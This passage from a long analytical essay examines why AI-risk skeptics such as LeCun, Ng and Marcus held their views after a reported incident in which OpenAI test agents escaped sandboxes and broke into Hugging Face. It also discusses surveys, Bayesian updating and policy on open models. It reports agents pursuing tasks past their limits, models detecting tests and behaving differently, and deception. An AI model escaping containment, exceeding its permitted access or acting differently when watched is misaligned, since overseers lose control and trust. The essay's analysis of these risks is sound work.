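Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who sided with LeCun on language models in 2023, conceded more to the proponents than LeCun or Ng did. In a post of 10 September, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defended Coxon against attacks on his character and wrote that Coxon had "rightly" accused the leading companies of hubris. He also saw good reason to believe that people at some of these companies sincerely fear extinction. As evidence, he reproduced a post by Evan Hubinger, an alignment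 researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Marcus doubts that a machine takeover would lead to human extinction. He assumes that superintelligent machines will exist one day, but he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon. He asks how motive and superintelligence would lead to the "complete annihilation of the human species", even if machines were trying to take over and nobody could unplug them. He says he has never seen a proponent answer this with any sophistication. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the actual extinction weak. He thinks proponents are in effect predicting a war but know very little about how wars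 work.

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't show how eight billion people would die, so Marcus had no reason to revise this objection. His position is stronger than one that relies on AI being weak, but it is also hard to test, because hardly any incident short of a mass killing would supply the step he is asking for.

His objection also covers only part of the risk. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, which doesn't require a machine to hunt down the last survivors. His headline is about 2030, so it doesn't address what to expect by 2060. And when he complains that no work funded by proponents has produced a working solution to "the core problem", he assumes that there is a core problem and that it remains unsolved.

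### Great PR or terrible marketing

All three men gave conflicting explanations of why the warnings had spread. Ng said in New Delhi that the fear had been "great PR" that helped companies convince investors their technology was powerful and campaign for rules against free models. LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus believes that the fear is mostly sincere but still brings in money, because investors "toss in billions more" each time.

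The skeptics also disagree about whether the warnings are sincere. Ng described them as a tactic. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", but according to Perfil also "honest", which would mean Amodei believes his own warnings. LeCun traced that belief to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put much of its money into AI risk. He said its followers in the labs suffer from "paranoia". In Paris he had said that the warnings were partly a way for companies to present themselves as ethical, and had spoken of an enormous superiority complex.

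Different explanations could be true of different people. But critics who are this sure that a warning has a bad cause, yet disagree about what that cause is, probably started from the view that the warning was false. Perfil's columnist observes that LeCun also has a stake, since AMI Labs is building a rival to language models.

Many other people were skeptical too. NDTV Profit lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "cheap" and "made up"; President Trump, who called the fear a "hoax"; and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who suspected that some of the alarm was publicity before stock market listings. The science writer Philip Ball blamed the industry for the story itself in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. These comments add little evidence about what agents will do.

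### Two readings of one break-in

Bengio gave the proponents' reading in mid-September, telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He named autonomous agents as the central threat, citing cybersecurity breaches and the manipulation of people. He wanted guardrails comparable to nuclear arms controls. Hinton warned the same month that AI could develop dangerous subgoals without any bad actor behind it.

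| | LeCun and Ng | Bengio and other proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agents got out | Inexperienced companies built poor test environments | Capable agents pursued a task past its limits, and people failed to contain them |
| Why the agents' obedience matters | It shows that they had no aims of their own | It shows that an incomplete instruction is enough to cause harm |
| What to do | Improve security and keep fixing faults | Slow down and agree on binding safeguards |
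| What the reading implies for later agents | Fewer escapes as companies learn | More damaging escapes as agents improve |

The two sides disagree about facts only in the bottom row. An agent can pursue its task past the intended limits *because* somebody built the sandbox badly, and most engineering disasters have causes of both sorts. Proponents have always claimed that people would make such mistakes under commercial pressure, so "it was bad engineering" doesn't refute them. But Bengio's phrase is stronger than the July incident supports, because OpenAI could still study its agents and change its precautions afterwards, which it could not have done if it had lost control of them.

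Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act puts both kinds of worry in one paragraph, which lists cyber capabilities alongside self-replication and difficulty controlling models. She says that Europe settled the argument in law this way. Legislators can't settle whether a danger is real by listing it, but the list does show how hard it is to separate Ng's "practical engineering problems" from the science fiction, since keeping an agent inside its test environment belongs to both.

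Bayes' rule shows why the incident changed so few minds. Suppose the chance that an agent like OpenAI's would have broken out somewhere by now was 90% if advanced AI is going to escape human control this century, and 60% if it isn't, because companies are careless either way. The incident is then 1.5 times as likely in the first case. Somebody who put the chance of such an escape at 0.1% should raise it to about 0.15%, and somebody who put it at 20% should raise it to about 27%. Both updates are correct, and they leave the two people further apart.

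For the skeptic's estimate to rise tenfold, the 60% would have to be 9%, so a skeptic should have raised his estimate sharply only if he had expected companies to contain their agents well. LeCun's earlier remarks about competent designers and isolated tests suggest that he did expect this, at least of people who build powerful machines. His explanation that these companies are bad at security would make what happened unsurprising, but he gave it only afterward.

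### What would tell them apart

The forecasters of 2023 came closest to agreeing on a test, a question about copying, resources and shutdown. The break-in doesn't settle it, because getting into someone else's system meets only part of the test. LeCun and Ng took no part in that project. LeCun didn't specify an incident that would worry him in his Seoul remarks, as 박 reports them, and neither did Ng in New Delhi.

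More escapes alone won't settle whether poor sandbox design is to blame. After any escape, a skeptic can call the sandbox badly designed, which is trivially true because it let something out. The design has to be judged beforehand. Security engineers from outside the company could inspect a test environment and declare it sound before the agents go in. If successive generations of agents stay inside environments that passed, then inexperience mostly explains the July escapes. If more capable agents keep getting out of such environments, poor workmanship no longer explains the escapes.

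A test of obedience would separate the causes more directly. Testers could leave a harmless gap in the wall, tell the agents plainly not to use it, and give them a task that would be easier if they did. If the agents stayed put, that would support LeCun's view that they do what they are asked, and suggest that clearer instructions would have prevented much of the trouble. If they used the gap anyway, that would show that the walls were only part of the problem. Bengio says that leading models often detect tests and behave differently in them, so obedience in the test would be weaker evidence than disobedience.

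LeCun is well placed to go first, by describing a sandbox he would consider properly designed and saying what he would conclude if an agent escaped it. Proponents should likewise say what evidence would lower their estimates. If far more capable agents stayed contained for several years, Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate of existential risk ought to fall.

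## What the skeptics concede: misuse, concentrated power and present harms

The break-in at Hugging Face didn't change LeCun's or Ng's views on extinction, but both accept that AI can do serious harm, as do Mitchell and Marcus. Such a concession is evidence that someone was persuaded only if they used to deny the danger. Otherwise, it may be something they believed all along, or a rival priority, meaning a danger they think deserves the attention extinction is getting.

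LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that people would use AI for harm as well as good, and gave phishing scams and misinformation as examples of harm. He also described Meta's checks for statistical bias. That year he told TIME that the printing press had also helped people spread lies, and that AI's benefits were so large that society might want to "live with those risks". He dismissed warnings about AI-designed pathogens and cyberattacks, comparing them to a James Bond film.

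His 2019 essay with Zador listed lost jobs among the real dangers of AI. In 2026 he called a prediction of 20% job losses "ridiculously stupid", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). He advised people to ignore AI researchers, including himself, and ask economists instead. The two positions are compatible, since AI can eliminate some jobs without causing mass unemployment.

LeCun worries most about concentrated power. In January 2026 he told a UK parliamentary group that the capture of information by a few companies was "the biggest risk I see in the future of AI", according to the CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026).

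Most of Ng's concessions are in his December 2023 statement to senators. He wanted lending software that doesn't discriminate and social media without foreign disinformation campaigns. He also worried that companies might use romantic chatbots to manipulate people for profit. He argued that tools for finding security flaws mostly help defenders, who can fix the flaws, but he made an exception for unequal contests, such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank.

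| Harm | LeCun | Ng | Mitchell or Marcus | Kind of concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Society may have to live with some: TIME, 2023 | People can misuse AI, as they can electricity: Ng, December 2023 | Mitchell finds it the most credible worry: The Hub, June 2023 | Held all along |
| Cyber attacks | Agents broke out of badly built sandboxes: Forlini, October 2026 | A danger when the attacker is far stronger: Ng, December 2023 | – | Some movement by LeCun |
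| Bias | Meta checks for it: LeCun, September 2023 | Lending software must be fair: Ng, December 2023 | Mitchell: Munk Debate, June 2023 | Held all along; a rival priority for Mitchell |
| Job loss | Rejects forecasts of mass losses: Capacity, May 2026 | – | Mitchell: Munk Debate, June 2023 | Rival priority for Mitchell |
| Disinformation | Bad actors will spread it: LeCun, September 2023 | Worse on larger platforms: Ng, December 2023 | Mitchell: Munk Debate, June 2023 | Held all along; a rival priority for Mitchell |
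| Control by a few companies | The biggest risk: CFA Institute, January 2026 | A lesser harm that agencies should study: Ng, December 2023 | – | Rival priority for LeCun |
| Unsafe design of language models | Agents can't foresee the results of their actions: CFA Institute, January 2026 | Engineers still have to corral AI systems: New Delhi, October 2026 | Marcus says the core problem of alignment is unsolved: his post of September 2026 | Held all along by LeCun; some movement by Ng |

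A dash in the table doesn't mean a denial. Mitchell's entries all date from June 2023, so they can't show whether she has moved.

LeCun's view of corporate power has hardly changed. In 2019 he called misaligned corporations and governments a more immediate existential threat than AI. In his October 2023 reply to Tegmark (also preserved on the forum page *Regulate Us!*), he called control of AI by a few companies a "catastrophe". In March 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

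The two shifts in position were small. In 2023 LeCun treated AI cyberattacks as film plots. By October 2026 he was explaining a real one, though he still thought companies could easily have prevented it. Ng told the senators that AI was "already very good at avoiding accidental harms", and three years later he said engineers had important work to do to corral it. But the products had changed from chatbots to agents in that time, so his standard may have stayed the same.

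### Where the concessions lead

A skeptic can concede that AI causes harm through bias and disinformation and still reject the argument for loss of control, because neither harm is one of that argument's four steps. Some of the other concessions are harder to separate from the argument.

Ng told the senators that YouTube had for years tuned its recommendations to maximise engagement, and that its employees weren't broadly aware that this amplified hateful content. Like LeCun's Facebook example in 2019, this illustrates an imperfect objective, the second step in the proponents' argument. Ng used it to argue for more transparency, and he can still reject the later steps.

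LeCun told the British parliamentarians that building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions was "a very bad way of designing systems". In the same session he repeated that governments should regulate uses of AI but not research and development. Ng made a similar distinction in 2023, when he described a model that a company is still testing in its data centre as "essentially a piece of math".

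But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They harmed another company before reaching any customer, so AI rules that apply only to deployment would not have covered them, though ordinary hacking laws might apply. Governments already regulate some research, such as work with dangerous pathogens, because a leak would hurt outsiders. LeCun and Ng could keep most of their principle by exempting research that can't affect the outside world. Even then, LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes implies that somebody should check that the sandboxes are secure.

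Ng also wanted stricter rules for companies with more users, since a platform with 100 million users can spread more disinformation than one with 100. That makes sense for disinformation, but one user may be enough to make a bioweapon. For that danger, he proposed treating a surge of new cures as an early warning, because he expected well-funded drug companies to be creating them quickly and cheaply before poorly funded terrorists could design a pathogen. This is useful because rich companies tend to get new tools first. However, new drugs go through years of trials and weapons don't, so governments would have to watch for discoveries in laboratories rather than wait for the drugs to go on sale.

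### Power and open models

LeCun favours open models because he fears concentrated power. Developers of open models publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run or alter a copy. He expects AI assistants to shape what people read and ask, and thinks people need a variety of them for the same reason they need a variety of news media. He also recommended federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by exchanging its weights while each keeps its own data.

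Bengio also fears concentrated power. He wrote in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that no person, company or AI should have too much power, and that AI could give one person or organisation more of it. But by 2024 his remedy was to let governments block the release of dangerous models and to put public representatives on the leading developers' boards.

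The two men worry about different kinds of power. A company that controls everybody's assistant can shape opinion, and free alternatives reduce that influence. If a model can help its user start a plague, publishing it gives more people that power, including some who will use it.

Each remedy also solves only part of the problem. A published model gives people a copy but not the chips to train its successor, so the richest companies still decide what comes next. LeCun acknowledged to the parliamentarians that Meta "used to be a leader" in open systems and had lost ground over the previous year. If governments instead limit publication and let five companies keep models that nobody else may have, those five become more powerful. Bengio's limits therefore reduce the concentration of power only if they also restrain what the companies do in private, and it's unclear whether a few public board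 members could enforce that.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work on the most advanced systems. He proposes a third approach, a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies, rather than "openness at all costs".

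Concern about concentrated power is a good reason to publish models of ordinary ability, but not a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people. LeCun may partly agree. He told the senators that his support for openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", but he gave no test for deciding which models should be.

Any such test has to account for publication being permanent. LeCun and Ng both argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can find the flaws, as they do with open-source software. This works for flaws that hurt a model's own users, who have a reason to install the corrected version, but not for misuse, because the harm falls on other people and an attacker will keep the old copy.

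LeCun also told TIME that open models had been available for several years without massive misuse. That's reasonable evidence about those models, but not about much more capable ones. A better test is how much a release would add to what attackers can already do. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public, so the case for withholding is strongest for the most advanced models and weakens as other models catch up.

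### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised extinction forecasts, set out a skeptical position with its own policy programme in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and organisations must then learn to use them.

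Mistakes slow this down further in areas such as medicine. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning against catastrophic misalignment. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. But this would not catch a machine that behaves well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which they regard as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to help people detect it.

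"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Such speculative risks deserve investigation, and Bengio says something similar about uncertain risks.

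On misuse, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They call the general approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, because the knowledge is already widespread and relying on a single barrier leaves everyone exposed when it fails.

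In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that attackers can use AI before slow organisations adopt it. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they would rather invest in defence.

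A few months' delay can still matter if defenders use the time. If attackers get a new model four months later than they otherwise would, a power company that fixes 30% of its remaining security flaws each month will remove about three-quarters of them during the delay. A company that fixes only 5% a month will remove less than a fifth. Delay helps more when defence is good, so governments have less need to choose between the two than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest.

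Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also sorts policies by whether they would still help if its argument were wrong. Most would, but encouraging open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The two still cautiously recommend encouraging them for now, provided that governments prepare to change course. Their case for open models is more careful than the one LeCun usually makes.

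### What both camps support

*AI 2027*, which appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised not to find any. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, then set out 11 points of agreement, which the magazine Asterisk published that November. They support these measures:

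- Fund research on alignment, and develop ways to control AI systems that work even if alignment fails.
- Don't let current AI run critical systems by itself, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.
- Require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training.
- Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
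- Build enough expertise in government to track and evaluate AI.
- Help useful AI spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it.
- Watch for companies making rapid advances in secret, especially by automating their own research.

LeCun and Ng had already supported parts of this list. LeCun told the senators that Meta welcomed work on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Ng wanted a law giving outside researchers access to information from large platforms. But audits during training go further than either man's position. LeCun wants governments to leave research alone, and Ng ties scrutiny to the number of users, which is zero for a model still in training.

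Agreement hasn't produced much law. In their 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete US federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety research.

The common ground is also mostly limited to the period before "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The signatories expected AI to function mostly as a tool until then, but within a year OpenAI's agents fit that description less well. The *AI 2027* team's median forecasts for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. They think alignment will be essential by then, because other controls will fail as machines become increasingly superhuman. They predict in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years.

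Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect companies to develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, but they accept that if this happens, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Few skeptics have named an event that would count so clearly against them. This concession also separates them from LeCun, who forecasts human-level AI within five to ten years. If he is right, he can't rely on their argument that change will be slow.

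## Why the objections persisted

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell accept many of the dangers that worry proponents, but years of argument haven't persuaded them about extinction. People on both sides tend to attribute their opponents' stubbornness to ignorance, money or pride. Such an explanation is useful only if it fits the researchers who stayed skeptical better than those who changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio are the best comparison, because they worked on neural networks alongside LeCun, saw the same systems develop and became alarmed.

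### Ignorance of the argument

LeCun knew the instrumental convergence argument, which he summarised correctly in 2019 (a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, so it acquires self-preservation as a subgoal) before giving his reasons for dismissing it. Mitchell had debated Russell by 2021. Ng's case is less clear. The off-switch argument wasn't among the answers he reported hearing, but Bengio's statement to the same Senate forum described a related danger.

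Ignorance could still be common among researchers who stay out of debates. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for it in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Each then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again.

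Field found two clusters of beliefs. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" believe it will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher if anyone in the 63% knew the name.

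Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field calls the link strong and suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it.

A handful of safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field's averages for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, their presence alone would create a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, even if familiarity had no effect on opinion within each profession.

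The group averages are more revealing. They run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-beating AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
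| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Academics, engineers and safety researchers hardly differ on self-preservation, the central idea of instrumental convergence. Half the sample expected it, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. The groups differ much more on whether people can always turn a bad system off. The numbers are rough because the sample included so few safety researchers, but they suggest that academics and engineers disagree with safety researchers more about step 4 of the argument, loss of control, than about step 3, harmful subgoals. Explaining instrumental convergence to academics and engineers wouldn't address their doubts about step 4.

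Respondents rated a passage by Russell as the most convincing of the four, but no passage had a statistically significant effect on their views. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 read each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Expecting different machines

LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, written for Alliancy after its reporter heard him in Paris, reports that he now disagreed with Amodei about the technology as well as the risk.

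Bengio once held similar views. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He understood the danger of misalignment, but he expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away and was "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first searched for its failures. Within a month or two its command of language impressed him, although he thought little was new in the design besides more computing power, more training and better data. He had also spent over two years working on a method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he could see how the remaining gap might soon close.

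Like LeCun, Bengio had known the argument for years, and he changed his mind because he revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. The same revision could alarm one of them and not the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both men raise the chance of human-level AI within 20 years from 10% to 90%. If Bengio already thinks such a machine would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, his estimate of the overall risk rises from 2% to 18%. If LeCun puts that chance at 0.1%, his estimate rises from 0.01% to 0.09%. Both estimates are nine times higher, but only Bengio has much reason to change what he works on.

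LeCun is calm about human-level AI because he expects the machines that reach it to have guardrails. His calm can't come from thinking it is remote, since he has recently forecast that it will arrive soon.

Ng doesn't fit this explanation, because he shared Hinton's view of language models. The skeptics in the forecasting experiment don't fit it either, since they expected very capable AI this century. Mitchell fits better, because she thought such machines were too far off to plan for.

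Proponents also have particular machines in mind. Someone who has spent years looking for one missing ingredient may overestimate how much finding it will achieve. Bengio may be doing this with reasoning, and LeCun with world models.

### Trust in engineering

LeCun has good reason to be wary of theoretical objections. When the AI researcher Ali Rahimi argued that machine learning needed firmer theory, LeCun replied on Facebook that this kind of attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. After that experience, Russell's coffee robot argument may sound to him like another theorist's claim that a proven method can't work.

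Field cites a distinction by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that describes this well. People who take an engineering approach start from the faults of existing systems and reason towards more advanced ones. People who take a philosophical approach start with very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current machine could carry out. Ng's comparison with aviation is an example of the engineering approach, and the coffee robot is an example of the philosophical one.

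Like LeCun, Hinton and Bengio kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. That experience may explain why LeCun was unpersuaded at first, but it can't explain why he remained so after they changed their minds. Success at building neural networks is also much better evidence about how to build them than about whether people will survive the worst failures.

Bengio's essay includes a story that shows two kinds of caution. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative thing was to play this down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Fermi was being careful about what a scientist may claim, and Szilard about what people should prepare for. Mitchell's demand for scientific evidence of an existential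 threat is cautious in Fermi's way. The chain reaction turned out to be possible, which favors Szilard's approach, but a historian could find plenty of false alarms that would favor Fermi's.

Proponents' occupations can mislead them as well. People who think AI safety is easy rarely devote their careers to it, so most safety researchers would think it is hard even if it were easier than they believe.

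### Very low starting estimates

Ng's estimate of one in 10 million explains why no single conversation could have alarmed him. Sources differ on LeCun's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as "a confident 0%", using a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Field describes it as "effectively zero" but cites a 2023 post by LeCun under the label "P(doom) < 1%".

If LeCun means the risk is exactly zero, no evidence could persuade him, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero never changes. But if he means "less than 1%", he could still be persuaded fairly quickly. For example, a person who starts at 0.9% and meets evidence ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not should move to about 8%.

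People at the other end of the scale face the same problem. Yudkowsky, whose figure on PauseAI's list is close to 100%, would need evidence about 99 times more likely if the danger is unreal than if it is real to move from 99% to 50%. The list also puts Hinton at about 50%, although La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) gives his December 2024 estimate as 10% to 20% within thirty years.

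A low starting estimate of the risk explains why someone changes their mind slowly, but the estimate itself still needs explaining. Ng got his by multiplying his judgements about three steps. LeCun's seems to follow from his confidence in engineers, so it is more a consequence of the previous explanation than an alternative to it.

### Employers and companies

LeCun had admitted that working at Meta influenced his opinion, but he was just as unworried about existential risk after he left, so he can't have been merely repeating his employer's position.

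On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of machines a thousand times more capable than they are (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). An Anthropic employee had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help, though nobody had yet checked the proof. Wang also defended Meta's safety record and mentioned that the company had delayed its Muse model for months (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

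So a senior job at Meta doesn't make a person skeptical. But Meta had also changed. LeCun said in early 2026 that it had lost its lead in open models, and alarm about open models does less harm to a company that depends on them less. Each man's public position may have suited Meta at the time.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, gives him a different interest, but that interest doesn't explain much about his objections because it could explain either alarm or reassurance. He gains if investors and customers decide that language models are a dead end. He would also gain if people thought language models were terrifying, since he says his own design would be safer. He does call language models intrinsically unsafe, yet he spends far more effort telling audiences not to panic, possibly because general alarm could bring rules on research that would hurt AMI Labs along with everyone else.

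Mitchell's objections are the hardest to attribute to money, because she works at a research institute and has no AI product to defend. She also rejected the argument at an earlier step than LeCun did.

Hinton and Bengio had something to lose by changing their minds, which makes the change more informative. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, so his reputation depended on AI as much as anyone's. He told TIME that changing his mind was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. In his essay, he writes that people want to see themselves as good and will look for reassuring arguments to avoid such a thought. That may explain why other AI researchers resist the conclusion, but Bengio had the same motive to resist it and accepted it anyway.

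Yoshua Bengio's incentives changed when he founded LawZero, which raises money to solve the problem he warns about. He would now find it awkward to announce that the problem was small. But he began warning about it before he founded LawZero, so the organisation can't have caused his initial alarm.

### Public commitment

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard published an experiment in which students judged the lengths of lines while other people appeared to give wrong answers. Students who had written down their own judgements before hearing the others were much less likely to go along with the group, even when they knew they would throw the paper away. The students who stood firm were right, so committing to a judgement can help people keep a correct view as well as a mistaken one.

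Public commitment may partly explain why some researchers kept their objections. LeCun and Ng had both publicly dismissed the fear years before 2023, whereas Bengio had called in 2019 for more research on the problem, so he had less to retract when he became alarmed. But people with firm opinions are also more likely to publish them. LeCun may have held his view strongly enough that he would have kept it even if he had never published it.

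Public commitment seems a weaker explanation in Ng's case, because he had publicly asked for someone to change his mind, which would have made changing it look admirable. The forecasters are a more ambiguous case. The skeptics among them hardly changed their views, even though the published report didn't name them. But they had already written down their reasons in the earlier tournament, and Deutsch and Gerard's result suggests that even private notes can make people less willing to change their minds.

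Bengio thinks that admitting error is hard, privately and "in the eyes of others", and he counts himself among those who have taken strong positions. He adds that being certain of doom and dismissing other people's views as science fiction are both incompatible with an open mind. That criticism applies to Yudkowsky, and to LeCun and Ng, who were still talking about science fiction in the autumn of 2026. By then Bengio had publicly become more hopeful about a technical solution, so his commitment to the warning hasn't stopped him from revising it.

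### Distrust of the messengers

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety, by which he meant effective altruists, "usually have an agenda to push". He pointed out that Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Paris he had also mentioned Open Philanthropy's part in funding Anthropic. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

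Such ties are a good reason to discount agreement within the group, since ten warnings from people who share friends, funders and reading lists may be little better evidence than one. But LeCun had rejected the same argument in 2019 when it came from two academics, Russell and Bengio. Ng also remained unpersuaded, though he said he respected the people who were worried.

LeCun's account of Amodei has also changed. In the autumn of 2026 he had called Amodei deluded but honest. On 22 November, the day of Wang's warning, he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers" so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press. NDTV notes that historians dispute parts of that story, and that Amodei had said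 in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open models. LeCun went from calling Amodei deluded to accusing him of scheming without changing his conclusion, which suggests that he distrusts Amodei partly because he disagrees with him.

Hinton also relies on what other people tell him. In November 2026 he said he had been attending lectures by Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training chatbots with human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Hinton found it terrifying to hear that AI might take control within 18 months, and planned to tell a group of government leaders. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. Leaders who heard the warning from Hinton, a Nobel laureate, could easily mistake one expert's forecast for the independent forecasts of two.

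### The possibility that the objections are sound

If an objection is correct, psychology isn't needed to explain why someone keeps making it. Useful evidence includes whether people with different interests arrive at the same objection and whether the skeptics drop arguments that their opponents have answered.

Doubts about power-seeking pass the first test. Thorstad and Tarsney question how widely the claim applies, and neither does so on behalf of an AI company. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, a summary that mostly favours the claim, also cites Gallow (2024), who accepts that agents with different goals would share some subgoals but doubts that seeking power is one of them. LeCun could have stayed skeptical about step 3 for similar reasons.

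However, he has mostly relied on other reasons. In 2023 he was still giving interviewers his argument from evolution, which Russell had answered in 2019. The argument isn't sound, at least as an answer to Russell. He probably kept using it because he trusted engineers and never thought they would build anything like the coffee robot.

Proponents don't always pass the second test either. Some still illustrate the danger with a machine that follows a badly worded order literally, although Ng's experiment with GPT-4 is evidence against that scenario. Bengio has adapted better and now talks more about goals that systems pick up unintentionally in training.

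Bengio's essay also gives an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is ignorant, greedy or proud. Two machine learning models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases unlike that data. Nobody has data on machines more intelligent than people, so LeCun, Hinton and Bengio can agree about almost every neural network built so far and still expect opposite things from such machines.

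## Whether to address the skeptics or the researchers who follow them

Someone who believes AI could destroy humanity and has a few hundred hours for persuasion can try to convince LeCun, Ng or Mitchell, or talk to some of the thousands of researchers and students whose views those three may influence.

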